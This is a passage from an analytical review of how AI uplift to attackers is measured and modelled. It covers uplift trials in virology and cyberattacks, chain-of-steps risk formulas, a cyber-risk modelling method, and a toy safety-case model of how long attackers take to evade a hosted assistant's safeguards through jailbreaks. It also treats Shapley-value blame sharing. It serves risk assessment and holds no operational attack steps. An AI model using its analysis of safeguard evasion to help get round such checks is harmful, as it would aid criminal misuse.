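| DNA design with code | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 points | 4.7 |
| Long virology design problem | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.9 |

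AI made no clear difference to participants' results on the long virology problem. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper the problem was based on. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks may have come from finding the right source, and giving the control group a good reading list would have narrowed the gap. The evidence for this is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology problem and the models sometimes refused to help.

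### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models from mid-2025, so the models' age can't explain much of the difference. The kind of work probably matters more. In a written test, only the answer counts, so a participant can get a good score by copying the model's. On most of the tests for which Zhang and colleagues had the data, the best model alone outscored the novices using AI. On a set of molecular biology questions, for example, models alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%.

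Participants in the laboratory had to handle the equipment, keep the cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy, none of which they could do just by copying an answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues point out that an expert can spot bad advice and ask a better question, whereas a novice may do neither. Their main outcome was also stricter, because a participant who finished only two of the three core tasks counted as a failure.

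*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. But results on digital tasks varied. In the laboratory trial, some of the worst advice was on a largely digital problem, choosing the right pieces of DNA and the chemicals to join them. The models often got these wrong, and the AI group ordered materials sooner without ordering the correct ones more often. In the computer study, people with AI did very well at designing DNA. They could program, which may have helped them use the models well and check the results.

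### Later trials and the models they cover

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted practice attacks, half of them with AI models from 2025 such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The uplift in completing a whole attack was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

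These results went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models in Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models run commands on a computer. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking. This was not a human trial and had no control group, but a control group was hardly necessary because the earlier trial had already shown that people almost never solved the harder challenges in eight hours. Sperisen and colleagues add that the challenges had no active defenders, and that AI may help defenders too.

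The laboratory trial faced a similar problem because companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. In a post for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors proposes running a large trial of several models about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. The trial cost $1.9 million, but the co-author considers money less of an obstacle than finding people who can run one. The proposal only suits releases that a company can partly reverse, such as by tightening the safeguards on a hosted model. It would not help with an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

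Two more studies from the second half of 2026 asked people to write plans, which experts then graded. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unnamed model that Amazon had not yet released. They had 527 non-experts plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used the model from the start, another used only internet search, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on another day. The researchers found what they call material uplift only for radiological attacks. Amazon then retrained the model and strengthened its filters, and the model no longer crossed the thresholds when retested.

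Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, for both new and revised plans. On a scale from 0 to 100%, that means 10 percentage points, so a rise in the likelihood of success from 1% to 9% would not count. For biological plans written with AI, the lowest of the average ratings for the likelihood of mass casualties was 2.6%. Even if the control group had scored zero, the improvement on that rating would have been too small to count. Although the study also used other measures, such as the accuracy of each step, its finding of no material uplift in biology does not mean that the model made no difference.

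Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller study. Ten novices used the company's open-weight Beam model and ten used a competing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6. Most participants scored zero, and one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

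### The choice of control group

Reflection AI wanted to know whether releasing Beam would add to the risk from open models. A control group using Kimi K3 suits that question because it provides a post-AI baseline with real people. But the company also concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, and its study had no group without AI to test this. The low scores do limit the possible uplift, since nobody can gain more points than their final score. That limit is loose, however, because each group had ten people and one of them scored 56.

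Imagine a task at which 10% of people succeed with ordinary web search, 25% with a search engine that includes AI and 30% with a new model. The measured uplift from the new model is 20 percentage points, or a ratio of 3, if the control group uses ordinary search, but only 5 points, or a ratio of 1.2, if it uses AI search. There would be no measured uplift if the control group used an equally good rival model, like model B in the fraud.

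People in the control group may also break the rules and use AI. If half the people assigned to ordinary search secretly used the new model, their group's success rate would rise from 10% to 20%, and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 10. Hong and colleagues checked for this. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. Such checks will get harder as more ordinary software includes AI, and an internet without AI will become a less realistic comparison.

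People outside a trial can also switch tools. Half of the RAND participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. A criminal could try another company's model instead. A trial that limits people to one model may therefore understate what they could do with all the tools available to them, but overstate how much they would lose if that model disappeared. Zhang and colleagues gave participants several models partly for this reason. That made the trial more realistic, but it also means the trial measured the combined uplift from all the models.

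Even in a trial, researchers assign access to a model, but participants decide how much to use it. In the laboratory trial, some of the AI group hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues accept that more proficient users might have gained more, although the people who used the models most were no more successful at growing cells. METR's post gives limited proficiency as one reason trials might underestimate a model's effect in the world, since people and software developers may need months to learn to use it most effectively.

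### Groups and rare individuals

Most uplift trials test people working alone, but a fraud crew works as a group. Suppose three crew members each attempt the same step independently, and one success is enough. If each has a 30% chance, the crew's chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If a model raises each person's chance to 40%, the crew's chance rises to about 78%, a gain of nearly 13 points from an individual gain of 10. But if the model raises each person's chance from 80% to 90%, the crew's chance rises only from 99.2% to 99.9%. A trial of individuals can therefore understate the uplift to a group or greatly overstate it, depending on how likely each member was to succeed without the model.

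Real groups also give each job to whoever is best at it, and a skilled colleague can substitute for the model. Gupta and colleagues describe an earlier RAND exercise that randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference. However, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams is a tiny sample. In its post, METR agrees that trials with teams of experts are essential for some threats, but says they are much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, and success is hard to define when the work is new.

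An average can also hide large gains by a few people. If 990 people out of 1,000 gain nothing from a model and the other ten each gain 50 percentage points, the average uplift is half a point. No trial of ordinary size would detect that, although it could be serious if one success is enough to cause a catastrophe. A trial might also include none of the people who would gain. If one person in 100 has the talent to exploit a model, a group of 77 has a 46% chance of containing no such person. The one high scorer in Reflection AI's study may have had that talent, or may just have been lucky. The company reasonably treats the score as an outlier when it compares averages, but it may be the study's most interesting result for assessing a rare and severe harm.

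Hong and colleagues found no type of participant who gained more than others, whether they sorted people by reasoning ability, biology experience or experience with AI, but only the cell-growing task had enough successes for them to check. In cybersecurity, the RAND trial found somewhat larger gains among novices. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports the opposite from a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, where experienced teams benefited and weaker ones did not. The contest was not a randomised trial, so the teams with AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because skilled people have little room to improve on an easy attack.

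### Small samples and distant harms

A trial that finds no significant uplift does not show that there is none, and Hong and colleagues do not claim that theirs does. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and outside experts and forecasters had also overestimated success. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, raising that chance to 90% would take roughly 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as took part.

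The researchers mainly reply that completion is too crude a measure when nearly everyone fails, so they also counted steps and pooled the tasks. Both analyses suggest a modest benefit. The pooled estimates are less secure than the main result because the researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. METR's post adds that the trial was still useful because it showed how rarely novices succeed without AI, which experts had disagreed about. Knowing that baseline would help policymakers interpret a future trial that found, for example, an uplift of 15 percentage points.

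Even a very large trial would measure success at the proxy task. Hong and colleagues gave participants a stocked laboratory and tested the steps separately, so nobody had to obtain materials, set up a workplace or combine the steps into a single project. No one carried out the plans that Gupta and colleagues collected, so the experts who graded them could only estimate whether they would work. Estimating the risk of the whole harm from success at one step requires a further calculation. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives a rough idea of how much smaller the increase in risk can be than the increase in success. Forecasters judged that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI multiplied success by five, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

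## From uplift at one step to the risk of the whole chain

An attacker usually has to get through several steps to do harm, and an uplift trial measures only one or a few of them. The chain formula connects the two. If s₁, s₂ and so on stand for success at each step, the probability of succeeding at all n steps is

P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁),

where the upright bar means "given". Each probability applies only to attempts that have got through the earlier steps. If the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the others, the conditions drop out and the step probabilities can simply be multiplied.

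### Five steps with even odds

Suppose an attack requires five independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.031. Now suppose AI raises the chance to 0.9 at one step, then at a second, and so on.

| Steps at 0.9 | Steps at 0.5 | Chance that the attack succeeds | Gain from the latest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.031 | – |
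| 1 | 4 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.101 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.182 | 0.081 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.328 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.590 | 0.262 |

Improving one step adds 0.025. Improving all five adds 0.559, compared with 0.125 if the five separate gains were simply summed. Removing any one improvement from the last row lowers the result by 0.262, about ten times what the same improvement added on its own.

Every improvement multiplies the chance of success by 1.8, so the gain grows down the table as the chance being multiplied grows. The improvements are complements, so each contributes more when more of the others are already in place. A model that helps with one step may add very little risk this year and ten times as much in two years, even if the model doesn't change, because other tools have made the remaining steps easier. The five leave-one-out effects in the last row add up to 1.31, which is more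 than the whole gain and impossible as a probability. Shapley values avoid this by averaging each improvement's contribution over the orders in which the improvements could arrive.

The last row is especially relevant to general-purpose AI, which can help at many steps at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 and linked to the Chinese state. AI carried out 80–90% of its tactical operations.

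### Bottlenecks and alternative routes

The steps in a real chain rarely have such similar chances of success. If four steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and the fifth has 0.05, the attack succeeds with probability 0.033, about the same as before. Making one of the easy steps certain raises that only to 0.036, while raising the hard step to 0.5 raises it to 0.328. In general, improving a step that succeeds with probability p can multiply the total by at most 1/p, so the largest possible gain comes from improving the bottleneck, the step most likely to fail.

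Some researchers define bottlenecks by cost instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources, then measured how much AI reduced its cost. This definition can pick out different steps from one based on the chance of failure. For example, renting servers may be expensive but almost certain to work, while guessing a password costs nothing but nearly always fails.

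Attackers may also have more than one way to complete a step. If they can try two independent ways into a network, with chances p and q, they get in with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q). With both at 0.5, that is 0.75. A model that raises one of them to 0.9 raises the total to 0.95, a gain of 0.20, which is half of what it would add if that were the only way in. So improving one substitute reduces the gain from improving another, the opposite of what happens with complements.

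Sometimes the attacker can use only one of the routes. A thief might get data out over the network or through an insider, but trying both would double the risk of exposure. When a model improves one of two routes, an attacker who picks the better one goes from a 0.5 to a 0.9 chance of success, the full gain of 0.40.

The people attempting the attack also differ. In a single chain, a fivefold gain at one step would multiply the total risk by five. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecasters expected such a gain among novices to only double the risk of an outbreak, possibly because novices account for only part of that risk. If their share is a quarter and the model helps nobody else, the new risk is 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2 times the old one.

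### A method for whole scenarios

In December 2025 a team led by the organisation SaferAI published a general method for such calculations, together with an application to cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The team estimates the expected damage per year from one type of attack as

number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

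Suppose that ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $4 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by 20%, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, to about $8.3 million. A trial that measured only the chance of success would show an uplift of only 20%, even though the expected damage more than doubled.

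The team began by combining types of attacker, target and attack into scenarios. It removed implausible or duplicate combinations and kept nine, ranging from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state conducting espionage.

The team built the chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access or moving through a network. A tactic became a step in the model only if failing at it would ruin the attack. Finer steps are easier to match with a test of an AI model, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that they can narrow what an expert's estimate covers. An expert asked whether a spy agency would get into a network can draw on everything they know about past break-ins, but if the question specifies one way in, the estimate leaves out the others.

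The third task is to estimate a baseline in which attackers have no AI, or none that helps. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt data and demand a ransom, the team started from about 700 groups that use rented ransomware. It assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of roughly ten people, that 40% of those gangs attacked companies of the right size, that 40% of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those broke in through a software vulnerability, which leaves about ten gangs. More cautious or more generous assumptions give between 1 and 40. For attempts per gang, one method gave 150 a year and another gave 350, and the team settled on 200.

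To connect AI to these numbers, the team used two benchmarks as indicators of what a model can do. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench tests models on 40 real software vulnerabilities. The team then ranked the tasks in each by difficulty.

Experts estimated how benchmark performance translates into risk. For each factor, they estimated what its value would be if criminals had full access to a model that could reliably do tasks up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After discussing the answers as a group, they estimated again. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Because each scenario needed about 50 estimates per person, the nine covered only the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios,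 the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates in the role of five invented experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible damages. Each round uses only one expert's ranges so that an optimist's estimates for some factors don't offset a pessimist's estimates for others.

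### What the cybersecurity models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimated more damage with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateur phishing, in which messages trick people into giving up money or access. The estimates rose further when the paper modelled an AI able to do every task in the two benchmarks. AI models have become much better at hacking since October 2025, so the estimates for that AI are probably the better guide to current systems.

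Estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But part of the fall came from their uncertainty ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

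The team calculated the average for each quantity as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. With a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 100, the average is 23.5. If the range narrows to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8. An expert who thought AI made no difference, but gave the narrower range for the scenario with AI, would therefore appear to predict that AI cuts the harm by more than half.

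The ransomware scenario for smaller companies allowed a direct comparison of human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average. For quantities, such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts often gave lower estimates, by up to 70%. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The humans therefore predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. The team suspects that its totals for the other scenarios may be too low for the same reason.

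### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

The team distinguishes three ways AI can help attackers. Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the number of attacks with AI, counting both actors and attempts, divided by the number without it. If AI makes attacks 1.5 times as likely to succeed and doubles their number, total damage triples, provided the damage per success stays the same.

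Target uplift, the ability to attack larger or better-defended victims, has no simple formula. The team looked for it by comparing paired scenarios, one with a small target and one with a large target.

| Type of uplift | What the models suggested for the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | Higher in seven of nine scenarios; not in state espionage or in data theft using bought passwords |
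| Volume | Largest in amateur phishing and in data theft; lower in state espionage |
| Target | No clear sign in ransomware; mixed signs in attacks on infrastructure |

For ransomware, the number of gangs attacking small companies rose, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure such as power or water facilities, AI drew relatively more attackers to large sites, especially at the higher capability level, but successful attacks grew less at those sites than at small ones.

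Most uplift trials measure something close to efficacy, because they give each participant a task and record who completes it. They can miss volume entirely. In the laboratory trial of 153 novices, the AI group grew cells about six days sooner, and people who finish sooner can try again sooner. Researchers also recruit the participants, so a trial can't show how many people would attempt an attack because a model made it look feasible.

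### Time costs and willingness to pay

A different model starts from how long an attack takes. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) developed it in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. They consider a hosted AI assistant whose safeguards anyone can evade with enough effort, and ask how many would-be attackers that effort would stop.

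The model has two main parts. A time-cost curve, p(t), gives the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The "willingness to pay" distribution, f(t), describes how long attackers are prepared to keep going, so the payment is in time, not money. With a attempts a year and damage D per success, the expected yearly damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. The assistant's uplift is R with the safeguarded assistant available minus R without any assistant, each calculated with its own time-cost curve.

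To find out how much safeguards change the curve, the developer pays a red team to try to break them and records how long the team takes to get answers to a set of harmful requests. An attacker who needs r answers and can get Q a day from an unprotected assistant takes r/Q days. With safeguards, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success, where E(r) is the time spent evading the safeguards.

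Here is an example with invented numbers, in which evading the safeguards doubles the time that everything takes. A hundred people try each year.

| How long they will persist | People | Success without the assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 3 months | 30 | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
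| Expected successes a year | | 1.3 | 7.2 | 3.5 |

The unprotected assistant adds 5.9 successes a year, and the safeguards reduce that to 2.2. They work best against people who give up early, preventing three-quarters of the successes among those who will persist for only a month, compared with a third among those who will persist for a year.

With a post-AI baseline, the "without the assistant" column would show what people can do with other available models, and the uplift could be much smaller. The formula also goes wrong if evasion takes too long, because it would predict that attackers do worse with the assistant than without it, even though they could stop using it.

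Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can set all of them cautiously. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, which leaves out volume uplift. A developer would therefore have to choose a number high enough to include people whom the assistant encourages to try.

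Developers can also use the model to estimate how quickly they must react when safeguards fail. In one simulation, a jailbreak (a way of getting round safeguards) suddenly made the safeguards useless, but the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. A developer who could fix the problem within a month would be in time, though a month would be far too slow for an attack that takes only a few days.

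### Gains that fade along the chain

In the five-step example, making one step 1.8 times as likely to succeed makes the whole attack 1.8 times as likely to succeed. Gains in speed or output at one step increase the output of the whole chain less reliably. Suppose a fraud crew can write 100 messages a day, hold 50 conversations and launder 20 payments. Tripling the number of messages does not help the crew if it already has more victims than it can handle. Output depends on the slowest stage, so even a large uplift at another stage may not increase it.

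Ordinary software development provides some evidence. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180%, but raised software releases by only 30%. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and release it. If writing code took 36% of the time spent on each release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. This is only one possible explanation, and it treats the rise in coding activity as a rise in speed, though the two are not the same.

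Criminals may have fewer stages, since nobody requires them to review their code or support their customers, but they still have bottlenecks. In the SaferAI models, the number of attempts per attacker was never the main reason risk increased, and the simulated experts cited bottlenecks such as a lack of infrastructure and the danger of attracting the police. The software evidence also comes from AI that speeds up one stage. Once AI agents can do the reviewing and testing too, the gains at the end of the chain could grow quickly.

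### Steps that share a cause

So far the steps have mostly been independent, but an attacker who is good at one step is often good at the next. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each of five steps 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average pass rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.031 chance of success, as before. But skilled attackers have a 0.590 chance of passing all five steps and the others have almost none, so the true average is 0.295, more than nine times as high.

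Ignoring the correlation can also cause an error in the opposite direction, by overstating uplift. If a model raises the unskilled attackers from 10% to 50% at each step and does nothing for the skilled ones, the average rises from 50% to 70%. Multiplying the averages gives a more than fivefold increase in the probability of success, from 0.031 to 0.168, but the actual increase is only about 5%, from 0.295 to 0.311.

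The chain formula gives the right answer if the probability for each step is conditional on success at the earlier steps. In the example without AI, an attacker who has passed the first step has an 82% chance of passing the second, because most attackers who pass the first are skilled. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* asked experts to assume success at the previous step. Each scenario also specifies the kind of attacker, which removes some of the variation in skill. But experts still have to adjust mentally for the remaining variation, and an expert who forgets will give answers that each look reasonable on their own.

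A Bayesian network can make the shared cause explicit. It is a diagram in which each node stands for an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities influence others. A table gives each node's probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The SaferAI team used simple Bayesian networks for its scenarios. Jackson and colleagues propose using them more widely to set limits on AI risk. They sketch one for phishing, in which AI's command of language and the quality of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious email.

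In a small version of the network with invented numbers, a crude email gets past the filter 20% of the time, and employees open 10% of those that arrive. For a convincing email, the figures are 50% and 40%. A crude email therefore has a 2% chance of being opened, and a convincing one has a 20% chance. If a fifth of emails are convincing, the overall chance is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20%, or 5.6%. If AI makes four-fifths of them convincing, the overall chance rises to 16.4%. This increase includes the effect of better writing on both the filter and the employees.

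The calculation can also run backwards, from an opened email to the probability that it was convincing. In this example, that probability was 71% before AI and is 98% afterwards. An investigator could use a similar calculation to work out which changes most likely caused a rise in successful attacks.

### Defenders' responses

Defenders can change the probabilities too. Suppose the company in the phishing example retrains its filter so that convincing emails get through only 20% of the time, the same rate as crude ones. The chance that an employee opens a malicious email then falls from 16.4% to 6.8%, close to its starting value.

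Because an attack needs every step in the chain to succeed, one strong defence can undo several improvements by attackers. If each of five steps has a 0.9 probability of success, the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.590. If a defender lowers the probability for one step to 0.1, the probability for the whole attack falls to 0.066. The defence works only if the attacker has no other way to complete that step.

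Some of the research that Jackson and colleagues review tested AI for both attack and defence. In one study, 54% of recipients clicked links in personalised phishing emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97.25% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If a filter did as well in everyday use, only 2.75% of the AI-written emails would arrive, and recipients would click links in about 1.5% of those sent. This is a best case for defenders, because attackers would test their emails against the filter and many organisations would be slow to install it.

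The SaferAI models leave out new defences because the team thinks attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers can use the AI without any safeguards. Both choices raise the risk estimates. To account for safeguards, the team suggests multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past them, which would be a simple addition to the chain.

### How well grounded the estimates are

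The weakest part of these risk models is the link between a test score and a criminal's chance of success. No dataset records how the success rate of ransomware gangs changes when an AI model solves a harder puzzle, so the experts have to guess. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, yet phishing had the largest estimated uplift of any scenario. That result may well be right, but it rests almost entirely on the general knowledge of a language model playing an expert rather than on the benchmarks.

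Human experts made odd judgements as well. One gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Small errors also compound along a chain. If experts underestimate each of ten steps by 10%, the product is 65% too low.

There is some evidence that experts can catch bad probability estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a test in which the team gave a reviewer twelve baseline probabilities, three of which it had falsified along with their justifications. The reviewer objected to all three. However, the test involved only one reviewer and one risk model, and the probabilities described the world without AI, where experts have experience to draw on.

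The method is also weak on rare disasters. The experts gave ranges for the average damage but not for the worst cases, and a few enormous attacks could account for much of the total. The team thinks its method probably underestimates risk when they do, and recommends modelling such cases separately.

Baseline data can also be unreliable. Jackson and colleagues note that security companies may exaggerate threats to sell their products. They also cite industry counts in which phishing attacks rose by 311% from the second quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2025. That period began more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so the rise can't be attributed simply to AI. They add that there is no standard method yet for converting AI evaluation results into probabilities.

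The SaferAI team advises against basing decisions on its exact figures. It defends publishing them because critics can dispute specific numbers and events can disprove them. One of its ransomware models predicts that once AI can do all of BountyBench, attacks per gang will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If a model predicted ten times the damage and no increase appeared, that would be strong evidence against the model. A match would be harder to interpret because AI, defences and criminal habits all change at the same time. The team therefore hopes to register predictions for uplift trials before they begin, which would test its single-step estimates under controlled conditions.

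## Shapley values as shares of a joint harm

Chain models can estimate how much AI adds to an attack when it helps with several steps, but each step's share of that total depends on the order in which the improvements are counted. In the five-step example, an improvement adds 0.025 to the chance of success if it comes first and 0.262 if it comes last. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages an improvement's gain over every possible order. The five improvements are alike, so the gain depends only on position, and each improvement's Shapley value is the average of the gains at the five positions, about 0.112. The five values add up to the total gain of 0.559.

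### The formula and its axioms

Game theorists call the contributors players, and v(S) is the harm with the set S available, as before. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time in random order, and that each takes responsibility for whatever harm their arrival adds. A player's Shapley value is the average of that addition over all orders. For player i among n players, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

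where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of players in S. An exclamation mark means a factorial, so 4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. The second bracket is the harm that i adds by joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the players in S arrive before i.

Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all of the following axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm, v(N).
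- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the harm is the sum of two separate harms, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Other sets of axioms lead to the same rule. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use a 1985 proof by Young that replaces the last two axioms with strong monotonicity. Under strong monotonicity, a player who adds at least as much to every group in one situation as in another must get at least as large a share in the first.

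Anyone who rejects the shares must reject at least one of the axioms, and some philosophers would. Friedenberg and Halpern cite a 1968 argument by Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so it makes no sense to say what fraction of it came from the carrots. On this view, a group can be to blame without the blame dividing among its members, which amounts to rejecting the efficiency axiom.

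The four players in the fraud (the crew, the payment channel and two interchangeable models, A and B) can arrive in 24 orders. Model A adds harm only if the crew and the channel are already there and B is not. That happens in two orders (crew, channel, A, B and channel, crew, A, B), so A's share is 2/24 of the total harm of 100, or 8.3. The crew completes the fraud in ten orders, the six in which it arrives last and the four in which it arrives third and a model arrives last. Its share is 10/24 of 100, or 41.7.

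| Contributor | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Crew | 100 | 41.7 |
| Payment channel | 100 | 41.7 |
| Model A | 0 | 8.3 |
| Model B | 0 | 8.3 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

The leave-one-out effect measures only what a contributor adds when it joins last, and by then B has always made A redundant. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which A joins before B. If B writes worse messages, so that a crew with only B does 90 units of harm, A's share rises to 10.8 and B's falls to 7.5.

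Because Shapley values are linear, we can add more realistic detail by splitting the harm into parts and adding up each actor's shares. Suppose the crew can do 30 units of harm with hired writers and 100 with either model. The first 30 units need only the crew and the channel, so the models get no share of them. Each model gets a twelfth of the other 70, or about 5.8 units.

### More models, smaller shares

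With k interchangeable models instead of two, the models as a group get a share only from orders in which the crew and the channel both arrive before every model. The probability of that is 2! × k! ÷ (k + 2)!, which simplifies to

2 ÷ ((k + 1)(k + 2)).

| Number of models | Combined share of the models | Share of each model | Share of the crew, and of the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
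| 2 | 16.7 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 49.2 |

Each model's share falls as models are added, because more models split their combined share. The combined share also falls, from a third to a sixth to a tenth, even though the fraud would still fail if no model were available.

This makes sense if the players are bargaining over a profit. Each of ten suppliers of the same part can't demand much, because the buyer can always go to another. In *Shapley values*, a post about measuring the impact of charitable work, Sempere (2019) gives the example of an organisation with one vacancy and three equally qualified applicants. The organisation gets 75% of the value of filling the post and each applicant gets 8.3%.

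The Shapley value is much harder to defend as a way of dividing blame. An industry with one dangerous model would bear a third of the responsibility for the fraud, while an industry with ten would bear 1.5% in total. Each additional careless developer would reduce the careless developers' combined responsibility and increase the bank's.

### Counting the models as one player first

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, avoids this by grouping players before dividing the total. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the calculation in two steps. First, the groups play against one another as single players, and each receives its Shapley value. The members of each group then divide its share among themselves.

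If A and B form a group and the crew and the channel stand alone, the first step has three players. All three are necessary, so each gets a third of the harm, or 33.3. A and B then split their third equally, getting 16.7 each. With ten models in the group, the group would still get 33.3, and each model would get 3.3.

If the models are unequal, the second step is less obvious. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) calculates what the group would have received in the first step if only some of its members had represented it, then takes Shapley values of those amounts. With the weaker version of B, the group would have received 33.3 if represented by A alone and 30 if represented by B alone. A therefore gets 33.3 if it comes first and 3.3 if it comes after B, an average of 18.3. B gets 30 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after A, an average of 15.

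The Owen value also treats each group as one player, however many members it has, which is a choice. The same paper mentions a variant by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga that weights groups by their size. In the fraud, this variant would give k models a combined share of k ÷ (k + 2), or half the harm for two models and three-fifths for three. So for the same fraud, adding a second model reduces the models' combined share under the Shapley value, does not change it under the Owen value, and raises it under the weighted variant.

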